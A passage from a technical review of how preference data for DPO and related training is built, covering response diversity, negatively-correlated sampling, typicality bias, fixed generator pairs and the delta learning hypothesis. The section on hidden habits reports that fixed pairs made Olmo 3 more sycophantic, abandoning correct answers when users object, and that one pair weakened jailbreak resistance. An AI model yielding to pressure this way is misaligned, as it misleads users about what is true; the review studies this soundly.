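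The coverage results matter more for preference data, because they describe the sets of responses that labellers would see. With four samples per prompt at temperature 1, on average 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival-oriented one. If the rates were the same on every prompt, these figures would correspond to about 4% and 8.5% of individual responses.

Coverage did not rise steadily as the temperature increased from 0 to 1. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it can reword every sentence in a response without changing the advice. The language of the prompt did affect the responses. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

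### Negatively-correlated sampling

The models could write traditional and survival-oriented responses, but rarely did so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced four separate requests with a single one, which began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively-correlated sampling, because including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction named none of the four values, coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values.

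Four independent samples of GPT-4o's answer to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. But the jointly written set included one answer that suggested spending five minutes on the task, one that offered to talk the task through, and one that defended slowing down as valuable in itself.

The request for diverse values must have made traditional responses much more common, as well as spreading them across sets, because negative correlation alone cannot account for gains this large. If each response still had a 4% chance of being traditional, at most 16% of sets could include one, even if no set contained two. Allowing the rate to vary between prompts raises that maximum only to about 22%.

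*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a reason why joint requests help. It argues that instruction-trained models can describe a range of answers but fail to reproduce it when each call requests a single answer. Separate calls start from the same prompt, with no record of the other answers. In a joint request, the model bases each new answer partly on the earlier ones.

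Jointly written responses are not strictly on-policy, even if the model being trained wrote them, because the dataset pairs them with the original prompt. The model would seldom write some of them in reply to that prompt alone.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. A single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all the responses. On the first turn of each conversation, labellers saw three jointly written responses and one default response. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, which helps separate real disagreement from chance.

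### Training on ordinary and negatively-correlated samples

To test whether better coverage improves training, Zhang and colleagues used 5,463 training prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, to build three datasets with four responses per prompt. The first contained four independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at temperature 1. The second kept PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 earlier models, also at temperature 1. For the third, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated all four responses as one negatively correlated set.

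A GPT-4o judge then labelled each dataset four times, once for each value, choosing the response that best expressed that value. When responses tied, the researchers chose one arbitrarily, so sets of similar responses produced more random labels.

They used the data in four ways:

- Prompting, with ten training prompts and their chosen responses shown to the model as examples.
- SFT on the chosen responses.
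- DPO after SFT, with three pairs per prompt, each matching the chosen response against one of the other three.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) after SFT. This reinforcement learning method samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward came from the judge's comparison of each new response with one from the dataset.

The researchers tested two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The same judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training produced no measurable shift towards the target value. The DPO results were as follows, with the 8B model's win rate first and the 70B model's second:

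| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively-correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |

Models trained on independent samples from one model learned almost nothing about traditional values, as expected from the coverage figures, or about secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. When nearly every response is secular-rational, few pairs contrast a secular-rational response with a different one. Negatively correlated samples improved the results for both traditional and secular-rational values.

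Across the four methods, two models and four values, negatively correlated samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was prompting the 8B model towards survival values, where their win rate was 43%, compared with 49% for the responses from 21 models.

One model with negatively-correlated sampling therefore beat ordinary sampling from 21 models, so the number of models is not the only limit on what a model can learn from preference data. This comparison is imperfect because the 21 models' responses were older and limited to 256 tokens. The study also did not try negatively-correlated sampling with several models. The comparison between the two single-model datasets is stronger because the same model generated both and only the sampling method changed.

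Some training runs were unstable. When the researchers used DPO with a beta of 0.05 to train the 70B model for self-expression, it counted upwards or repeated itself, so they raised beta to 0.2 for that run. They adjusted GRPO's KL penalty separately for each setting to prevent similar failures, so the GRPO results isolate the effect of the data less well than the SFT results do.

Zhang and colleagues consider their negative result, that ordinary samples fail to teach these values, stronger than their positive one. The positive result covers only two value dimensions. It also depends on one judge that supplied the labels and scored the trained models, so it shows that the models learned the judge's preferences. The study did not test whether negatively-correlated samples improve mathematics, coding, factual accuracy or general helpfulness. The most useful contrast on a mathematics problem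 is usually between a right and a wrong solution. Independent samples already provide that contrast whenever the model solves the problem only some of the time, and asking for diverse values would not obviously help.

### How instruction training reduces variety

A pretrained model imitates text by many writers, so its continuations vary. Most base models have also had instruction training, which makes their continuations less varied.

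Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained for the task. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT, in wording and on an automatic measure of meaning. A third measure, which counts how often outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial experiments on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, although the researchers suspected that their measures did not suit long answers.

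Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, but variety fell further, and so did performance. A larger beta is therefore not a dependable way to preserve variety in practice, even though the formula for the ideal policy suggests it would work.

More recent work follows variety through a full modern training recipe. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at each stage on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety:

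| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think and Instruct lost variety at different stages, which Karouzos and colleagues link to the data. Think's SFT examples came from only two models, while Instruct's came from a broader range of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT and recovered part of the variety Think had lost, so DPO then had more to remove. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model kept 93% of its variety, though they were no better than it at creative writing.

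Other evidence also points to the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and dataset. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also cites a study by Liu that attributes the loss of variety to the preference stage instead. In that study, SFT preserved variety but DPO reduced it. After DPO, between 40% and 79% of questions on a truthfulness test got answers with only one meaning.

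Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how many distinct answers the 16 samples amounted to. The estimate fell from about 3.4 for the pretrained model to about 1.8 after full training, and to 1.3 on a test of school mathematics. The variety of wording stayed stable or increased. Two samples from an instruction-trained model can therefore look different but make the same point. A labeller comparing them mostly judges phrasing, so DPO will learn preferences about phrasing.

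Some of this loss is desirable. On creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the pretrained model's variety, but a judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. On tasks with checkable answers, part of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a Python programming test. Losing mistakes can still matter for preference data, because a plausible wrong answer makes a useful rejected response.

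### Typicality bias in preference labels

Labellers may contribute to the loss of variety by favouring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. To represent the bias, the paper adds a term to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log ref(y | x)

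Here the reference model is a pretrained model, and its log-probability serves as a measure of how typical a response is. A positive α means that labellers favour the more typical of two equally good responses. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives a policy proportional to

ref(y | x)^(1 + α / beta) × exp( true quality / beta )

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so training exaggerates the pretrained model's tendencies. Suppose two responses are equally good and the pretrained model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the probabilities become 92% and 8%, even if no labeller thinks the second response is worse. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature to one sixth over whole responses.

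To look for the bias in real labels, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. People still tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for whole responses. Typical responses may also be clearer or better organised than equally correct alternatives, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for those qualities.

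*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfect estimate of people's preferences would preserve the bias, so collecting more labels would not remove it. If a model trained on such labels then becomes the base model for another dataset, its samples start out less varied.

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* resembles negatively-correlated sampling. A single prompt requests several responses and a probability for each, as in "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". The average difference in meaning between jokes, measured across several models on a scale with a maximum of 100, was 30.0 with separate requests, 58.8 with a plain request for five jokes, and 62.5 with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for a list. For poems, the figures were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9 in the same order. Both kinds of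 joint request lowered quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models.

The paper also includes a mathematics experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition problems, another model solved them, and the researchers trained smaller models on the solutions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests before training. It scored 26.1% after training on problems requested one at a time, 30.5% with problems requested in lists, and 32.7% with lists that included probabilities. This shows that requesting problems in lists can produce better training data for mathematics, but the experiment used SFT and varied the prompts, whereas DPO compares different responses to the same prompt.

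### Similarity between different models' outputs

Adding a second generator may not add much variety, because different models often give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between vectors on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For 79% of model and request combinations, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in product descriptions.

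These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed many of the original responses and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same format.

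Some similarity remains after this correction. Pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors and found an average similarity of about 0.8 within each model, close to the original result.

When asked for a metaphor about time, these newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of responses. The rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver and many rarer images, though much of this variety came from five models that often offered several metaphors at once. Among responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the river is also an ancient and common human metaphor. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

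Five rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, all raised the variety of the embeddings. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 34%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Rewording a prompt may therefore spread responses more evenly over ideas the models already use without adding many new ones.

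The effect of a second generator on preference data depends on how its habits differ from the first one's. If two models write a certain kind of response at rates p and q, a pair with one response from each contrasts it with another kind with probability

p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)

If both models have a rate of 4%, the share of useful contrasts is 7.7%, the same as for two samples from one model. If the second model's rate is 40%, the share rises to about 41%.

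## What changes when one, two or many models write the responses

The responses in a preference pair can come from one model, a pool of models, or two fixed models. With two fixed models, the stronger one always writes the chosen response and the weaker one the rejected response, so nobody has to label the pairs. Responses from different models usually differ more than two samples from one model do, but some of the extra difference comes from the models' habits and is unrelated to quality.

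### Shortcuts in pairs from two fixed models

Suppose the stronger of two models uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%. If the stronger model always writes the chosen response, DPO rewards bullet points whether or not they help the reader. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived a formula for how well such a feature predicts the label:

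accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p − q|

Here p is the share of the chosen generator's responses that have the feature, and q is the same share for the rejected generator. Predicting from the feature alone means picking the response with bullet points, or guessing at random if both responses have them or neither does. In the example, only the chosen response has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one has them in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The other 38% are random guesses, half of which are right on average. The prediction is therefore right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs, which matches the formula.

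Collecting more pairs does not remove the shortcut, because p and q are properties of the two generators. The shortcut predicts the label about 75% of the time whether there are ten thousand pairs or a million. A figure for the whole dataset can also hide stronger shortcuts within it. For example, the chosen generator might use headings 60 percentage points more often than the rejected one on maths prompts, but 60 points less often on an equal number of coding prompts. Across the whole dataset, headings would not predict the label. But a language model can easily tell maths from code, and choosing the response with headings for maths and the one without for code would predict the label 80% of the time.

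If one model writes both responses, a feature is equally likely to appear in either, so any shortcut must come from the labeller's choices. Suppose a model uses bullet points in half its responses, and the labeller prefers the bulleted response in 70% of the pairs where only one response has them. Bullet points then predict the label 60% of the time. If the labeller always preferred them, this would rise to 75%, the most that any yes-or-no feature can reach with two independent samples from one model. With two fixed generators, the limit is 100%.

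In a pool of models, the same model may write the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another. The formula then uses the average of p − q over all pairs, where positive and negative differences can cancel. They do not cancel if the habit is correlated with quality. For example, if stronger models write longer answers, a judge that picks the best answer will tend to pick long ones, however many models are in the pool.

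### Fixed pairs compared with a judged pool

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues started from a preference dataset that the Allen Institute for AI had built for a small Olmo 2 model, with responses written by many models and labelled by a judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from two models of the same family, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. They trained with length-normalised DPO for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, and used separate tests to select the settings.

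OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the dataset was designed, averaged 38.75% on four tests before DPO. DPO on the original data raised this average by 4.80 points. With responses from five different pairs of models, the change ranged from −0.88 to +0.67 points and averaged −0.14.

Curci and colleagues also trained other models, and tried mixing several generators without a judge. One mixture combined seven of the models from the fixed pairs. The other used nine models, which the researchers sorted into three tiers by their benchmark scores, with the response from the higher tier always marked as chosen. The table shows the change in the average score on seven tests, in percentage points:

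| Trained model | Original pool with judge | Average of five fixed pairs | Best fixed pair | Seven generators, no judge | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.32 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.64 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

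The original data and the fixed pairs differ both in which models wrote the responses and in how the researchers decided which response was better, so comparing them cannot show how much the number of generators matters. The mixtures without a judge are more informative. With nine generators, three of the four models did better than with the average fixed pair, but they closed only between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to the original data. The judge's labels, or other differences between the datasets, presumably account for the rest.

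Nine generators also beat the best fixed pair for only two of the four models, although nobody could have known in advance which pair would be best. The mixture of seven did worse, perhaps because each of its models had a fixed role. Three always wrote chosen responses and the other four always wrote rejected ones, so their habits could not cancel out as the pool argument requires. In the mixture of nine, the three models in the middle tier wrote both kinds.

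Several measurements suggest that the policy was learning shortcuts from the fixed pairs. During training, it gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward about 27% more often than with the original data, yet its test scores barely improved. This higher accuracy alone is weak evidence of shortcuts, because a clean difference in quality is also easy to learn. But Curci and colleagues also found obvious differences in form. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B and in 87% of pairs from two Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% in the original data.

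Pairs of Olmo 2 models wrote responses of similar length and still gave poor results, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses to school maths problems using 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another, compared with 50% for chance. These figures cover only maths prompts, and the researchers did not retrain with the formatting differences removed, so they did not show directly that formatting caused the poor results.

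A learning rate that worked for the original data often badly damaged models trained on fixed pairs, so the researchers had to search among much lower rates.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Other experiments showed that two fixed generators can work very well. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can improve a model even if both responses in each pair are worse than the model's own. They attribute the improvement to the "delta", the difference in quality between the two responses.

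Their main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before DPO. The original Tülu 3 preference data came from a pool that included models with about 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. On their 11 tests, the 3B model was about as good as the model they were training, and the 1.5B model was much worse. They also tried other small pairs:

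| Preference data | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, with GPT-4o labels | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best fixed pair matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The fixed pair's score was 0.4 points higher, but that difference is too small to mean much, especially as Geng and colleagues kept the best of five random seeds for that pair. They obtained a similar result with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the fixed pair and to 54.8 with its own pooled and judged dataset.

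The fifth row of the table shows the effect of changing only the labels. Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to relabel the responses from the two Qwen models, replacing the rule that the larger model's response is better. GPT-4o agreed with the rule in 80.5% of pairs, and the trained model's average hardly changed. For this pair of generators, labelling without a judge did little harm.

Imitating weak responses can make a model worse, even when DPO on pairs of them makes it better. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, show this on GSM8K, a test of school maths, where the starting model scored 76.0%. SFT on responses from a weaker model lowered the score to 46.4%, while DPO on the weak pairs raised it to 81.5%. SFT trains the model to imitate the weak responses, whereas DPO trains it on the difference between the worse response and the better one, so the model can become better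 than both.

In a deliberately artificial experiment, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold sections and the rejected one had two. When prompts asked for bold sections, the average number the model wrote rose from 5.9 to 81.1, with nearly every word in some answers in bold. Using SFT on the three-section responses instead lowered the average to 4.4, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1. The average hardly changed when both responses had three sections. The mechanism that lets a model surpass weak examples can therefore also exaggerate a formatting difference between two generators.

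Geng and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof for a much simpler learner, logistic regression. The student and both teachers are vectors, and a model is more accurate the more closely its vector aligns with the correct one. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors. If the chosen teacher is more accurate, this difference points partly towards the correct vector, even when both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors also affect the update, but in many dimensions, errors in random directions rarely line up with the student's own. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

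The proof assumes that teachers' errors are random, but a language model's habits are not. A larger model may use more bullet points in almost every response, which the student could learn as a shortcut, and two models from one family may share mistakes with each other and with the student. The proof applies to typical pairs of teachers, so it does not rule out particular pairs whose differences are mostly misleading.

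Geng and colleagues tested how large a quality difference DPO needs between chosen and rejected responses. They made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. The trained model's scores rose until the quality difference reached about 0.55 points, as rated by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also brought little further gain once the model that wrote them was about as strong as the model being trained.

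Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and either the 14B or the 32B model wrote the rejected ones. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this does most harm when even the rejected responses are much better than the model's own, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely.

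The chosen responses can also come from the model being trained. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of its 3B sibling, which raised the 8B model's average on eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2. The gain is small, but the training data contained no example better than the 8B model's own most likely answer.

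### Fixed and judged pairs in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues adopted the method for Olmo 3, using Qwen3-32B to write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones. For the 32B version of Olmo 3 Think, DPO improved 14 of 17 test scores. Scores rose from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Scores fell on both tests of following precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval and from 37.0 to 34.4 on IFBench. The same two scores fell for the 7B version.

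For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues found that fixed and judged pairs complemented each other, so they used both. The 7B model's dataset had 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. For the judged pairs, GPT-4.1 picked from the responses of 23 open models.

Using newer, stronger models in the judged pool did not improve results until Ettinger and colleagues also increased the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. The delta learning hypothesis predicts this, because if every model in a pool is strong, even the worst response may be good, which leaves little difference to learn from. A developer who updates a pool may therefore need to keep some weak models in it.

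### Hidden habits that pass to the trained model

Two generators differ in everything one does more often than the other, and some of these differences may be impossible to see in any single pair of responses. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one such habit in Olmo 3. They asked a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answer, for example by telling it to acknowledge its mistake. The sycophancy rate is how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 objections.

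For the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model, the sycophancy rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the fixed pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on the fixed pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

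The training data contained almost no conversations that would teach this directly. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user made a factual correction. In those, the user was usually asking for missing facts, and both responses provided them. An automated method also failed to find the responsible examples, since removing up to 60,000 of the pairs it flagged had only a weak effect.

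Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through DPO's implicit reward. With two fixed generators, the reward that best explains the labels is the log ratio of the probabilities that the two generators assign to a response. A policy that learns this ratio from ordinary prompts may also apply it to situations the dataset never covers. To test this, they trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of generators. The log ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

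Training on the judged half of the Olmo 3 data increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. DPO slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose original data came entirely from a judged pool. Replacing those responses with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised the sycophancy rate to more than twice its level after SFT. Judged pools may still increase sycophancy, because larger models tend to be more sycophantic and also tend to write the responses that judges prefer.

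Geng and colleagues saw a similar effect on safety. Their best pair lowered Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7, while the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so on safety Tülu learned to prefer the worse example. It makes sense to take chosen responses from the larger model only for qualities in which it is better.

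### What reasoning models learn from such pairs

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so researchers can test whether a model learns correctness or something else from preference pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two datasets of mathematics solutions for training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA. In the first, the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions in each pair, and the researchers marked a correct one as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. In the second, a 7B model wrote the chosen solutions and a 3B model the rejected ones, and nobody checked the answers. Training on either dataset improved Nemotron-8B by a similar amount.

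Lee and colleagues then kept the 3B model as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models to write the chosen ones. Mathematics scores improved only slightly as these models got stronger. Scores on science questions and programming, which were not in the training data, improved more steadily. A judge rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five aspects of reasoning, and the gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened on all five. The gap in ratings for whether each step followed from the previous one grew from 0.96 when the weakest of these models wrote the chosen solutions to 2.08 when the strongest did.

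Another experiment used a single generator, Nemotron-4B, and varied whether the chosen and rejected solutions were correct. The pairs for all four combinations came from the same 3,500 problems. Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. The average rose most when the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect, but it rose even when these were reversed.

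Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in whether the answer is right. This makes it hard to explain why the model improved both when trained to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones and when trained on the reverse. The two preferences should push the model in roughly opposite directions, so the improvement probably comes partly from something unrelated to the preference, such as general effects of further training or chance. By contrast, reversing the labels made Geng and colleagues' model worse. Lee and colleagues' four combinations also differ little, with 1.1 points between the best and worst.

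Their data-selection experiment is better evidence that reasoning quality matters. They started with 16,500 pairs written by a 32B and a 3B model, and built subsets by keeping the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in one aspect of reasoning. On hard mathematics problems, models trained on these subsets scored within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full dataset. Choosing pairs by how well each step followed from the last worked most consistently. Pairs from the same two models therefore vary widely in value, and a judge can still help find the best ones.

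### Safety training on a model's own responses

For safety, some of the strongest results come from data that a single model wrote. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After supervised fine-tuning, they applied DPO using the same 10,000 safety prompts for every model, but varied the source of the responses. In the single-model design, the model in training wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The pooled designs selected in the same way from the responses of six similar models, or of those six plus GPT-4o and four larger open models. In three other designs, the model in training always wrote the rejected response, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger model or the human-labelled dataset.

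The researchers then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests. Their main measure is the share of responses to which GPT-4o gave the highest score for harm. A second measure counts every response that lacks a standard refusal phrase, such as an apology. Averaged over the six models, the results were as follows, with lower figures better:

| Preference data | Most harmful score from GPT-4o | No standard refusal phrase |
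|---|---|---|
| Own responses, reward model picks | 14% | 54% |
| Pool of 11 models, reward model picks | 22% | 36% |
| Pool of six similar models, reward model picks | 28% | 63% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o chosen, own response rejected | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model chosen, own response rejected | 55% | 85% |
| Human-preferred response chosen, own response rejected | 57% | 86% |

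By GPT-4o's scores, each of the six models was safest after training on its own responses. For three of the six, the advantage over training on responses from the pool of 11 models was 3 points or less, which could easily be chance with only 100 requests. On the second measure, training on the pool's responses was as good or better for all six.

GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide, because a response can be harmless without containing a refusal. After training on the pool of similar models, one Mistral model avoided standard refusal phrases 89% of the time, but only 3% of its responses got the highest harm score. Still, the two measures disagree, so the case for using a model's own responses rather than a large pool is weaker than the case against always choosing another source's response over the model's own.

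This result seems to conflict with the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which training on a model's own responses made it refuse less. But most of the pairs in that experiment contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues started from models that often complied and paired the extremes of several samples, so they probably had more pairs that contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer.

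To explain the poor results, Wang and colleagues tested how easily a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the trained model wrote the rejected ones, the two groups hardly overlapped, and the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. Once the policy could recognise GPT-4o's style, the pairs had little further effect on training, so they could teach it little more about safety. When the model wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, the groups overlapped and the loss fell slowly. Across all the datasets, safety was best when the responses were moderately easy to separate. When they were very hard to separate, the labels may have carried too little information.

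Attempts to remove particular shortcuts did not help. In the design that used human-preferred chosen responses, one model's rate of most harmful responses was 51%. It was 49% after the researchers matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. Subtler shortcuts may have remained, or the labels may have been at fault. A response from a better source is not always the safer one, whereas the reward model's choices were at least meant to reflect safety directly.

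The designs hardly differed in general ability. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and averaged scores on five common tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each trained model, no multi-model design averaged more than 0.01 above the model's own responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, although they write in the abstract that data from several models gives better general performance. The one consistent exception among the individual tests was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where choosing GPT-4o's responses raised scores by 0.04 to 0.11 compared with the model's own responses. For one Mistral model, a fall from 0.43 to 0.37 on the knowledge test MMLU offset part of that gain. These tests do not measure how well a model writes or follows instructions, so they could miss much of what DPO changes.

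An earlier comparison, made in 2024 by the developers of Tülu 3, also favoured including the trained model's own responses. Average performance improved when they added on-policy responses from their SFT model to preference data made only from other models' responses, and their final dataset combined both kinds. The result supports mixing the two, but it does not show that a model should learn from its own responses alone.

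### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Part of the disagreement arises because "multi-model" covers different designs. In Wang and colleagues' worst datasets, the rejected response always came from the model in training, so DPO could reduce the loss by moving the policy away from its own style and towards that of the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues mostly took both responses from models other than the one in training. Their two generators also belonged to the same family, which makes an extreme difference in style less likely, though Curci and colleagues show that such differences can still occur within a family.

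Length may explain some of the difference between those two studies. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was usually much longer. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen response averaged 709 tokens and the rejected one 777, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit. A policy that learned only about length from those pairs would have learned to write shorter responses and to stop repeating itself.

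The trained models also differed in how strong they were relative to the models that wrote the responses. Geng and colleagues' best pair was one model about as good as the trained model and one much worse. A pair such as Gemma 2 27B and 9B is different, because both are far stronger than a model with 1 billion parameters. This resembles the cases where Geng and colleagues found that DPO did harm. But relative strength doesn't explain every result, since the 1B Olmo 2 model also got worse when the rejected responses came from another 1B Olmo 2 model.

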